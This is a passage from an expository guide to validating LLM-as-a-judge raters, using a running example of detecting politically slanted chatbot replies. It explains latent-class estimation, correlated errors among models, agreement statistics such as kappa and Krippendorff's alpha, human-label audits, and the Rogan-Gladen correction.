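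*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) covers two medical tests given to the same people in two populations, one of which has more of the disease. Two yes-or-no tests give four patterns of results, and since the four shares add up to 1, only three are free to vary. One population therefore gives three equations for five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. A second population adds three equations but only one unknown, its own prevalence. The resulting six equations can be solved for the six unknowns if the two prevalences differ. Three raters on a single population also work, with seven equations for seven unknowns.

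(The equations always have a mirror-image solution, in which every label and every error rate is reversed. The analyst has to assume that the raters are better than chance to choose between the two.)

A developer with three raters and no labels can apparently get everything the certificate needs if it assumes conditional independence. This means that among replies that are truly slanted, knowing whether one rater made a mistake doesn't help predict whether another did, and the same holds among replies that aren't slanted. Raters can then agree more often than chance only because their ratings depend on the truth, so their agreement carries information about it.

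The table shows the latent-class solution with unlimited data when the assumption fails. Three raters each have the sensitivity and specificity of the running example. On a randomly chosen fraction of replies, all three give one shared verdict, as if they were a single rater, and on the rest they err independently.

| | True values | No shared verdicts | Half shared | All shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
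| Share truly slanted | 30% | 30% | 23% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the raters share no verdicts, the method estimates their quality correctly. When they share half, it makes mediocre raters look good, and when they share all, it makes them look perfect. Each rater flags 25% of the replies in every column, and the independence model fits every column exactly, so the developer cannot tell from the verdicts which column applies.

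### How independent are language models' errors?

Half is a realistic amount of sharing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. It included only questions that both models got wrong, since two good models will naturally agree on right answers. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

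People who sit the same test would probably share errors too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that models shared more errors if they came from the same company or, on the HuggingFace leaderboard, had the same architecture. More accurate models shared more errors even after accounting for these similarities. This matters for raters because a developer who wants a second opinion will naturally choose another strong model.

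Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the key, because a wrong answer counted as correct if both models gave it. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models.

Their models are now fairly old, but newer ones have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs from a public test set. Each was right 91–93% of the time. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, the same as for the "half shared" raters in the table above.

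Hossain and colleagues translate such correlations into an effective number of independent raters:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

- Ten small open-weight raters: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5
- The three frontier raters: 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

The formula describes how much evidence the votes carry, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean three or four raters could replace the ten. They also found that the errors of frontier raters and small open-weight raters are only weakly correlated, at about 0.07. A developer could therefore build a more independent panel by mixing the two, but on this test a majority vote of the three frontier models was still more accurate than that of a mixed panel of eleven (93.3% against 91.5%). These findings required labels, because error correlations can't be calculated without knowing which verdicts are wrong.

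The cause of the shared errors is uncertain. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. It models the dependence between raters explicitly, which can improve on assuming independence, but each term for shared errors adds an unknown. Three raters on one set of replies give only seven equations, and the model that assumes independence already uses all of them. A larger panel provides more equations, but the result then depends on choosing the right form for the dependence.

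Using two populations, as in Hui and Walter's method, also requires each test to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both, as stated in the abstract of *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), a veterinary paper. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this often fails for LLM raters because their error rates can depend on what they read, so rates measured on one agent's work may not apply to another's. The problem is worse in a test of neutrality. If the two populations are left-leaning and right-leaning replies, the method assumes equal error rates in both, which is what the developer wants to certify.

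### Fourteen raters that agree too easily

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of how far a large panel can get without labels. The researchers took 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and had 14 LLMs write comments to help the students fix them. All 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts had labelled every comment from six of the models, and about 7.5% of those comments were invalid.

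Most of the raters accepted more than 96% of the valid comments (the true positive rate), but typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones (the true negative rate). Because so few comments were invalid, wrongly accepting most of them barely lowers overall accuracy. A rater with rates of 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted every comment.

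The errors also overlapped heavily. If each rater missed 75% of invalid comments independently, all 14 would miss the same one about 2% of the time. Even if each missed 85%, the figure would be only about 10%. In fact, about 26% of the invalid comments got past all 14, so the panel was unanimously wrong about them. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement, is zero for a unanimous panel whether the panel is right or wrong.

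Voting helped only somewhat. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. Letting any four raters veto a comment raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid ones. But Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the right number.

They also tried using regression to estimate each model's share of valid comments and each rater's error rates together. With no labelled data, the largest error in a model's estimated share was 15.8 percentage points, which was worse than with the simple votes. With labels for one model's comments, the regression matched the best vote, and with labels for five models, the largest error fell to 1.2 points.

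This isn't quite a test of Dawid and Skene's method, which uses the pattern of verdicts on each item. The regression used only the share of each model's comments that each rater accepted. A high share can come from a lenient rater or from good comments, and the shares alone do little to show which. Jain and colleagues also studied only one task, with models that are no longer current. Still, the result shows how much a modest amount of human labelling can add to a very large number of verdicts. The raters gave about 193,000 verdicts in all, and people spent roughly 200 hours labelling the comments of five of the six models.

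### Alarms that need no answer key

Disagreement between raters is more useful than agreement, because two raters who give opposite verdicts on a reply can't both be right, whether or not they are independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this to build an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy for every label. A program then checks, for each possible combination of label counts in the unknown answer key, whether all the raters could meet the minimum. If no combination allows this, at least one rater must fall below the minimum.

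His example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The graders, GPT-4 and the researchers who built the dataset, can each choose answer A, answer B or a tie.

| | Prefers A | Prefers B | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Researchers | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose we require both graders to be right on more than two-thirds of the pairs of each kind. GPT-4 chose A only four times, so the answer key can contain at most five As. If it contained six, GPT-4 could have been right on no more than two-thirds of them. By the same reasoning, the key can contain at most 14 Bs, because the researchers chose B ten times, and at most four ties, because GPT-4 declared three. These limits add up to 23 pairs, but there are 25, so we can tell without reading any of the answers that at least one grader fails the requirement.

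In a longer paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off for any requirement above 46%. That seems to be a mistake, because his published counts of how the two graders' choices line up are compatible with an answer key of 5 As, 15 Bs and 5 ties, under which both graders are right at least 60% of the time on every label. The alarm's logic is sound, but this example supports a threshold of about 67%.

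*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) describes an earlier version for yes-or-no verdicts. Three LLMs graded a fourth LLM's arithmetic. Two of the graders, Mistral-Large and GPT-4-Turbo, disagreed so often that they could not both have met the standard, whatever the correct answers were.

The alarm doesn't identify which rater is at fault. More importantly, the absence of an alarm is little evidence that the raters are accurate. Raters that always agree don't trigger it, whether they are all perfect or all wrong about the same items. The 26% of invalid comments that all 14 of Jain and colleagues' raters missed would not have contributed to any alarm. The method therefore can't certify a group of raters as good, though it can expose a bad group, and it becomes less sensitive as raters share more errors.

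### Tasks with mechanical checks

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct. A proof checker can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, and a test suite can run code and check its output. A developer can use these results to measure a rater's sensitivity and specificity without human labels. This fits the argument above, because the results don't come from the rater or from anyone's reaction to it.

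Park and Choi made a comparison of this kind using a strong LLM judge that read the agent's work, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. When success depended on how the simulated users behaved, 44% of the changes the judge accepted had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. When success could be verified from the work itself, its false acceptances fell to zero. They conclude that access to the relevant facts mattered more than the quality of the judge.

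A program can pass all its mechanical checks and still fail on an input that nobody tested. In the Singapore study, the students' programs came with test cases, but no test could determine whether a comment would help a student. Political slant has no mechanical check, and we couldn't infer a rater's accuracy on slant from its measured accuracy on proofs or code.

### How reuse spends a test set

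Reference labels can provide the evidence that a rater's own data cannot, but only as long as they stay separate from tuning. A developer who uses them to choose between versions of the rater has used them for tuning, even without training on them.

If a developer tests 20 versions of a rater on the same 200 labelled replies, chance alone will make some versions look better than others, even if all 20 have a true accuracy of 81%.

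- Standard error of one version's score: √(0.81 × 0.19 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points
- Expected lead of the best of 20 over the average, if they err independently: 1.87 × 2.8 = 5.2 points

With 200 labels, the highest-scoring version would score about 86% on average, but only about 81% on fresh labels. With 1,000 labels, that exaggeration would shrink from about 5 points to 2.3. Versions of the same rater usually share many errors, so their scores rise and fall together and luck inflates the top score less. If the correlation between their scores were 0.8, the exaggeration with 200 labels would also be about 2.3 points.

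Developers usually look at a score, change the prompt, and test again, rather than testing a fixed list of versions. Each new version therefore depends on earlier scores on the same test set. After enough rounds, the rater may fit peculiarities of those 200 replies that have nothing to do with slant.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to slow overfitting to a reused test set in *The reusable holdout*. The developer tunes the rater on one labelled set, and a program keeps a second set, the holdout, hidden. The program measures each new version's accuracy on both sets. If the two figures are close, it returns only the tuning-set figure, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, the rater has probably overfitted to the tuning set, and the program returns the holdout figure with some random noise added. The threshold is also slightly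 random, so that the developer can't work out the holdout's contents by submitting a series of carefully chosen versions.

Each time the program returns a holdout figure, it uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget is gone the developer needs new labels. The method allows many more tests than ordinary reuse, as long as most versions don't overfit. It works best with large holdout sets, because the noise has to be big enough to hide individual items and small enough to leave the score useful. With 200 labels, chance already moves a score by almost three points, which makes it hard to meet both conditions.

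## Checking the rater against human raters

### Collecting the labels

Protecting a test set from overuse is worthwhile only if its labels are good. To get good labels, the developer starts by randomly sampling everything the rater has scored, including replies that nobody complained about. In the running example, this means sampling from all 1,000 replies, not just the 200 that users reacted to.

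Only slanted replies can be used to measure sensitivity, so a rare fault needs a large sample. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 138 slanted replies. To contain that many, a random sample needs about 460 replies if 30% are slanted, and about 4,600 if 3% are. A developer can get by with somewhat fewer labels by sampling flagged replies at a higher rate and then weighting the results, as in the correction for verification bias. This is safer than weighting user reactions, because the developer chose the sampling rates and knows they don't depend on whether a verdict was right.

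*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for human labels in a different way. Other language models score all the items, and the method then draws 20 random subsets. People label only the subset on which the rater's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them over the whole set. On average, this reduced the error in the rater's estimated agreement with people by 18.7% compared with an ordinary random sample, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. That may be acceptable while a developer is still improving a rater. It is harder to accept when certifying one, because the size of the bias depends on how the other models behave, and they may share the rater's mistakes.

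The people who label the sample should not see the rater's verdicts, because seeing them may make people more likely to agree. In *LongDS-Bench*, a test of AI agents on long data-analysis tasks, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to sort the tested models' mistakes into categories. When annotators categorised 200 mistakes without seeing the agent's labels, they agreed with it on 81.5% of them. For another 200, annotators saw the agent's label and evidence and judged whether the label was appropriate, and agreement was 89.0%. The two samples contained different mistakes, but Xu and colleagues chose the second partly to include borderline ones, which should have lowered agreement. It is also sensible to hide which chatbot wrote each reply, since Morabito and colleagues found that people's opinions of a chatbot depend on how it is introduced.

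The labellers used to check the rater should not include anyone whose feedback tuned it. A rater tuned on a few reviewers' corrections may pick up their habits, and those reviewers will then find it accurate. New labellers still need the same written criteria as the rater, or disagreements may only show that they were doing different tasks. But if the criteria define political slant badly, the rater and the labellers can all apply them correctly and agree on the wrong answer. Labellers who share a political outlook can also make the same mistake, so a test of slant needs people with different views.

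Each reply should get several labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, simulated decisions about whether to allow or suppress a chatbot's output. Decisions based on one label per item differed from those of the whole population of labellers on 30% of items. Using three labels per item instead of one also did more to help the simulated developer choose a good rater than the other changes they tried.

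With only one human label per reply, a developer can't tell whether a disagreement is the rater's mistake or the labeller's. Having a second person review only the disagreements biases the result in the rater's favour. Agreement can rise, because the second person may find that the rater was right, but it can't fall, because they never see the replies where the rater and the first labeller made the same mistake.

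Finally, before anyone computes a result, the developer should decide which statistic to use, what minimum value counts as a pass, how to treat the margin of error, and what happens if the rater fails. Otherwise the developer could easily choose a statistic that the rater happens to do well on.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of replies to which the rater and a person give the same label. The examples below treat the reference labels as correct, although real ones contain errors. In the running example, percent agreement is 81%, compared with 70% for a rater that never flags anything.

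Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, meaning what the two would get if each kept flagging at the same rate but their labels had nothing to do with each other:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The rater in the running example flags 25% of replies, and 30% are truly slanted.

- Chance agreement: 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.60
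- Kappa: (0.81 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.525

The rater that never flags anything has a chance agreement of 0 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.70 = 0.70. Its observed agreement is also 0.70, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Researchers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 moderate, one between 0.61 and 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch proposed these bands in 1977 and admitted they were arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how common the fault is. If only 3% of replies were slanted, a rater with the same sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 90% would have 89% agreement but a kappa of only 0.21. A developer who reports only one of these numbers could make the same rater look better or worse on new traffic. Publishing the full table of verdicts against labels avoids this problem.

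Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad, which is wrong for scores on a scale. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / chance weighted disagreement)

Linear weights count a two-point disagreement twice as much as a one-point disagreement, and quadratic weights count it four times as much. As a made-up example, two raters each score 100 replies from 0 to 2. A person gives 30 replies a 0, 40 a 1 and 30 a 2, and both raters give each score as often as the person does. Both agree with the person on 80 replies. On each of the other 20, one rater is off by one point and the second by two.

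| | Off by one point | Off by two points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Krippendorff's alpha is useful when there are more than two labellers or when some of them skipped some replies. Like kappa, it is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Observed disagreement comes from comparing labels on the same reply, and expected disagreement comes from comparing random pairs drawn from all the labels, whoever gave them. Like weighted kappa, alpha can give partial credit for near misses. For the rater in the running example, alpha is 0.524, almost the same as kappa.

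The statistics can differ more than this on the same labels. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, had three people score a university chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Their agreement about correctness was 0.687 by Krippendorff's alpha, about 0.60 by linear-weighted kappa averaged over pairs of people, and 0.519 by Fleiss' kappa, an unweighted version for several labellers. They often split between a 1 and a 2, which Fleiss' kappa counts as full disagreement. An agreement of 0.687 is usually called "substantial", and 0.519 "moderate".

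### A blind audit of 450 answers

Xu and colleagues also checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rater that produced LongDS-Bench's main results. It compared each AI agent's answer with a reference answer and marked the agent's answer correct or incorrect. Three annotators judged 150 answers each, following the same instructions as the rater. They saw the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, but not the rater's verdict or its reasons.

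| | People: incorrect | People: correct | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater: incorrect | 212 | 9 | 221 |
| Rater: correct | 22 | 207 | 229 |
| Total | 234 | 216 | 450 |

The rater agreed with people on 419 of 450 answers (93.1%), and kappa was 0.86. The margin of error on the agreement rate is about 2.3 percentage points either way. The rater accepted 22 answers that people rejected and rejected 9 that people accepted, so it was probably a little lenient. If errors in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time.

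It is a good result for a fairly easy task, as the rater only had to compare an answer with a key. The audit's main weakness is that each answer got only one human label, so some of the 31 disagreements may be slips by the annotators. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the five models that LongDS-Bench tested, so the rater was not independent of the systems it scored. (It finished last, which at least gives no sign of obvious favouritism.)

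Xu and colleagues balanced the 450 answers by verdict and subject area instead of drawing them at random from everything the rater scored. They aimed for 225 answers that the rater had marked correct and 225 that it had marked incorrect, although the published table shows 229 and 221. They also took the same number from each of six subject areas, even though one has 19 tasks and another has only three. A balanced sample is an efficient way to find both kinds of error, but ordinary traffic usually has a different mix of verdicts, which affects most of the statistics.

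The effect can be large. In the running example, 72% of flagged replies and 16% of unflagged replies are slanted. If a developer labelled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies and forgot to weight the results, the rater would appear to catch most of the slanted replies.

| | Random sample | Half flagged, half not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | 81% | 78% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.525 | 0.56 |
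| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.75 |

In LongDS-Bench the effect is small because the rater accepted roughly 41% of answers, averaged over the five models, which isn't far from half. Weighting the audit to match that rate raises agreement from 93.1% to 93.7%. The share of correct answers that the rater accepted falls from 95.8% to about 94%, and the share of incorrect answers that it rejected rises from 90.6% to about 93.5%. Lenient errors still outnumber strict ones, but by about 1.6 to 1 instead of 2.4 to 1.

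### Comparing the rater with a second person

A kappa of 0.52 could mean that the automated rater is poor or that the task is hard. Researchers often try to tell which by measuring how well people agree with each other. If two people who label the same replies reach only 0.54, it seems unfair to expect much more from the automated rater.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, compared an automated rater with human experts. To study how chatbots respond when a user disputes an answer, they used Llama 3.3 70B to label 32,340 replies. One label recorded whether the chatbot had maintained, softened, abandoned or replaced its original claim. On a sample of 320 replies, the rater agreed with an expert 70.9% of the time (kappa 0.52). A second expert labelled 100 of the same replies without seeing the other labels, and the two experts agreed on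 69.0% (kappa 0.54). Alnasser and colleagues suggest that much of the difficulty lies in telling the categories apart and is not specific to the rater.

Their own data cast doubt on the idea that the rater struggled mainly with ambiguous replies. If that were so, it should have done well where both experts chose the same label, but it matched them on only 31 of those 69 replies (44.9%). The experts disagreed about another 31, so the rater could have agreed with the first expert on at most 62 of the 100 replies that both experts labelled, which is below the human baseline of 69%. It only appeared to match that baseline because its own figure came from a larger sample. Most of its errors were about degree. With the four labels merged into "kept" and "dropped", it matched the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time.

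GPT-5 also matched the human baseline in Morabito and colleagues' study, but one person's scores there predicted another's so poorly that matching the baseline doesn't show GPT-5 could measure the quality of the work.

An automated rater can match a low human baseline without detecting any slanted replies. In a made-up example, two people each flag 30 of 100 replies as slanted, but only 15 of these are the same replies. They agree on those 15 and on the 55 that neither of them flags, or 70% of the replies. An automated rater that never flags anything also agrees with each person on 70%, yet it misses all 15 replies that both people thought were slanted. Kappa shows the difference here, as it is 0.29 between the people and 0 between the rater and either person. But matching the people on kappa would only show that a rater agrees with them as well as they agree with each other, and both of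 them may make many mistakes.

Replacing human raters with an automated rater that makes mistakes just as often can also make the overall results less accurate. When several people score replies, some of their mistakes cancel out. A single automated rater has the same biases on every reply, so scoring more replies doesn't reduce their effect.

Some comparisons with people are also unfair because they compare the automated rater with the majority label of several experts, but compare each expert with only one other expert. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five experts label 135 items for each of three rating tasks. The kappas between the automated raters and the experts' majority label were 0.82, 0.84 (with quadratic weights) and 0.77, all within the range for pairs of experts. But the automated raters had an easier test,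 because a majority of five is usually more reliable than one expert.

Suppose that each of five experts is right about a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, independently. Two experts will agree 68% of the time, and the majority will be right 94% of the time. An automated rater that is right only 70% of the time could also agree with the majority 68% of the time. It would then match the human baseline, the rate at which two experts agree, despite being clearly less accurate than any of the experts.

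### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a fairer comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their test is meant to show whether a rater could replace one member of a group of at least three labellers:

1. Set one labeller aside.
2. For each reply, measure how well the rater's label and the absent labeller's label match those of the remaining people.
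3. Calculate the share of replies on which the rater does at least as well as the absent labeller, and the share on which the labeller does at least as well as the rater. Ties count for both.
4. Run a statistical test of whether the rater's share is greater than the labeller's share minus an allowance, called ε.
5. Repeat this for every labeller. The rater passes if it succeeds against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

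The allowance is there because a developer may accept slightly worse labels from an automated rater, which costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They tried the test with six LLMs on ten datasets and found that the models could replace people on some tasks but not others.

The allowance can decide the result. Suppose that over 100 replies the rater beats one labeller on 8, loses on 12 and ties on 80. The rater then wins or ties on 88% of replies, and the labeller on 92%. The rater easily succeeds with an allowance of 0.2 but fails with an allowance of 0.1, because the difference is too uncertain. The developer should therefore choose the allowance before seeing any labels.

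The test puts the rater and the absent labeller through the same comparison, which fixes the problem with majority labels. But in its basic form it can still pass a useless rater. Suppose the example above has a third person, and each person flags 30 of the 100 replies. Each pair has 15 flags in common, and all three flag the same 10. One person is then set aside and compared with the rater that never flags anything.

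- On 10 replies, everyone flagged the reply and the person beats the rater.
- On 10 replies, only this person flagged it and the rater beats the person.
- On the other 80, they tie.

The rater and the person it is compared with each do at least as well as the other on 90 replies, so the rater passes, even with the stricter allowance of 0.1. Giving slanted and unslanted replies equal total weight would expose the rater's flaw. So would checking how well the three people agree, because a kappa of 0.29 suggests that their labels shouldn't be used as a standard yet.

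### When more than one label is reasonable

Some replies can reasonably be called either slanted or not slanted, for instance because the criteria don't settle how much an omission matters. The discussion so far has treated all disagreement between people as noise around a correct answer. Guerdan and colleagues study how replies with more than one reasonable rating affect the validation of a rater.

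Labels can be collected in two ways. In a forced choice, each person picks one label. With a response set, each person picks every label they think is reasonable. The table shows two replies that look identical under forced choice, assuming that half of the people who find both labels reasonable choose "slanted".

| Out of 100 people | Reply A | Reply B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only "slanted" is reasonable | 40 | 20 |
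| Only "not slanted" is reasonable | 60 | 40 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 40 |
| Choose "slanted" when forced | 40 | 40 |
| Include "slanted" in a response set | 40 | 60 |

If a reply counts as slanted when at least half of people consider that label reasonable, then reply B is slanted and reply A is not. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, forced-choice labels can't distinguish such replies, even with no careless mistakes and an unlimited sample. Labels can distinguish them if every combination of answers has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "could be either" and telling people to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. In their simulations, one label per item with this option was as useful for choosing a rater as three labels without it.

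Forced choice is especially misleading when people and raters resolve their doubts differently. Suppose people choose "not slanted" whenever they are unsure about reply B, so only 20 out of 100 call it slanted. A rater with the same opinions that chooses "slanted" when unsure will call it slanted on 60% of runs. Comparing majority labels would make this rater look wrong, and a rater with quite different opinions could score better. Carelessness by the labellers mattered less to the choice of rater in the simulations, because it affects all the raters' results in similar ways.

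Guerdan and colleagues tested five models on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments that people have rated for toxicity. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Small, Mistral Large, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini, all now outdated. The original labellers had to choose a single answer, and the data combine "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers did not have real response sets. They assumed that some fraction, β, of the people in this combined category would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable, and repeated the analysis with different values of β.

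For each value of β, the study measured how often each model would make the same decision as people about whether a comment was toxic, with a cut-off of 50%. It also examined which model a developer would choose using various agreement statistics. With hit rate, the ordinary comparison of majority labels, the developer would always choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the mean squared error between people's and models' response sets, the choice would be Mistral Small or GPT-3.5 Turbo, depending on β.

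| Same decision as people | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Model chosen by hit rate | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Model chosen by response-set error | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

According to the abstract, the usual methods can select a rater that performs 34% worse than the one an alternative method selects. This appears to be the result at β = 0.3, where hit rate selects a model that scores 0.55 and the best available model scores 0.84. But when β is 0.2 or less, hit rate selects the best model and response-set error selects a much worse one. At β = 0, response-set error selects a model that agrees with human raters only 6% of the time.

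Mistral Small's scores are also what we would expect from a model that called every comment toxic. Such a model would nearly always be wrong when β is low and few comments count as toxic under people's labels, and always right when β is high enough that they all do. If Mistral Small did this, the winner at β = 0.3 was not very good at telling toxic comments from other comments. The experiment is strong evidence that the choice of rater can depend on how people treat doubtful cases, but weaker evidence that any one statistic is the right one to use. To estimate β, a developer would have to ask at least some labellers for response sets.

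The later version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. According to a summary on daily.dev, it covers nine commercial models and eleven rating tasks, and again finds that using forced-choice statistics to select raters leads to worse choices. The larger number of tasks makes this finding more convincing. A summary on PaperNotes puts the improvement from using response sets at up to 31%, which is the largest improvement, not a typical one.

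### Pass marks from essay scoring

Testing companies faced the question of when to trust an automatic scorer long before LLMs. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), of the Educational Testing Service, set out pass marks for automated essay scoring in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*:

- The quadratic-weighted kappa and the correlation between automated and human scores should both be at least 0.70.
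- Neither should be more than 0.10 below the figure for two human scorers.
- The average automated and human scores should differ by no more than 0.15 standard deviations, with a stricter limit of 0.10 within groups of test-takers.

A correlation of 0.70 means the automated scores account for about half of the variation in the human ones. Using a fixed minimum along with a human baseline is a good idea because it generally stops a developer from excusing a poor rater by pointing to poor agreement between people. The rater in the running example fails the kappa requirement with a score of 0.525 (weighting makes no difference with only two labels). The LongDS-Bench rater would easily meet it.

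These pass marks don't automatically apply to other tasks. Trained readers usually score essays on a short ordered scale, and whether a rater passes depends partly on how widely the scores are spread. The earlier rater was off by one point on 20 of 100 replies and had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.83. If the person had given 80 of the replies a 1, 10 a 0 and 10 a 2, a rater that also made 20 one-point errors and no others would have a kappa of 0.50 and fail.

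A rater can also agree with people for the wrong reasons. If longer essays tend to be better, a scorer that mostly counts words may match human scores quite well until students learn to write more. Chen and colleagues found that surface features could reproduce two-thirds of MT-Bench's human votes, which suggests LLM raters may have a similar problem. Checking for this takes both a random sample and test cases constructed for the purpose, such as long, bad answers.

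Agreement statistics also do not distinguish between more and less harmful errors. The rater in the running example misses 120 slanted replies and wrongly flags 70 others. A rater with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 71% would have an almost identical kappa, but it would miss only 30 and wrongly flag about 202. A developer who uses the rater to find replies for a person to review would probably prefer the second rater, while one who automatically blocks whatever the rater flags might prefer the first. For either purpose, it makes more sense to set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity, based on how much harm each kind of error would do.

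## Correcting scores for the rater's errors

### How far off a score can be

A rater's misses and false alarms partly cancel out in a chatbot's overall score. In the running example, they leave the score at 25% instead of the true 30%.

The agreement rate doesn't show how many of the rater's misses and false alarms cancel out. Agreement of 81% means that the rater is wrong about 190 of the 1,000 replies. If all 190 errors were misses, it would flag 11% of replies, and if they were all false alarms, it would flag 49%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves more generally that a rater with agreement r can give a score that is wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction, as long as there are enough items of the relevant kind for it to get wrong.

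Comparing two chatbots doubles the possible error, because one score may be too high by 1 − r and the other too low by the same amount. The scores are therefore guaranteed to rank the chatbots correctly only if the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 38 points when agreement (r) is 81%. For example, a chatbot that is slanted 30% of the time could score 49%, while one that is slanted 60% of the time scores 41%. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and agreement would have to exceed 99% for both models to guarantee the right ranking when they are two points apart.

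This is the worst case; if the errors shift every chatbot's score by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. In a simulation by Dorner and colleagues, a rater ranked models almost perfectly even though it had the right answer to only 60% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and chose a wrong answer at random for the rest.

Real models don't make mistakes at random, and the results were much worse when the researchers used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were right, as the answer key. They created fictitious better models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's mistakes, and GPT-4's key ranked these models badly out of order. When Claude and GPT-4 had made the same mistake, correcting it lowered the better model's score. In a more realistic test, using Llama-3 70B's answers (79% right) as the key also badly disturbed the ranking of the ten models that led the Helm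 leaderboard in July 2024, though it didn't fully reverse it. Those models are old, but the same thing can happen whenever a rater marks systems that answer more accurately than it does.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Verdicts alone leave the developer with one equation and three unknowns. A developer who knows the rater's sensitivity and specificity can solve that equation for the third unknown, the slanted share:

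Slanted share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

- Running example: (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30

The rater flags 10% of unslanted replies, so it would flag 10% of all replies even if none were slanted. The other 15 points are due to slant. But the rater flags slanted replies only 50 points more often than unslanted ones, so each point of slant adds half a point to the flagged share, and the 15 points mean that 30% of replies are slanted. For the same reason, uncorrected scores make chatbots look more alike than they are. If one chatbot slants 10% of its replies and another slants 40%, this rater would flag 15% of the first chatbot's replies and 30% of the second's.

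In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM raters. The formula corrects only the total, so the 120 slanted replies that the rater missed are still unflagged.

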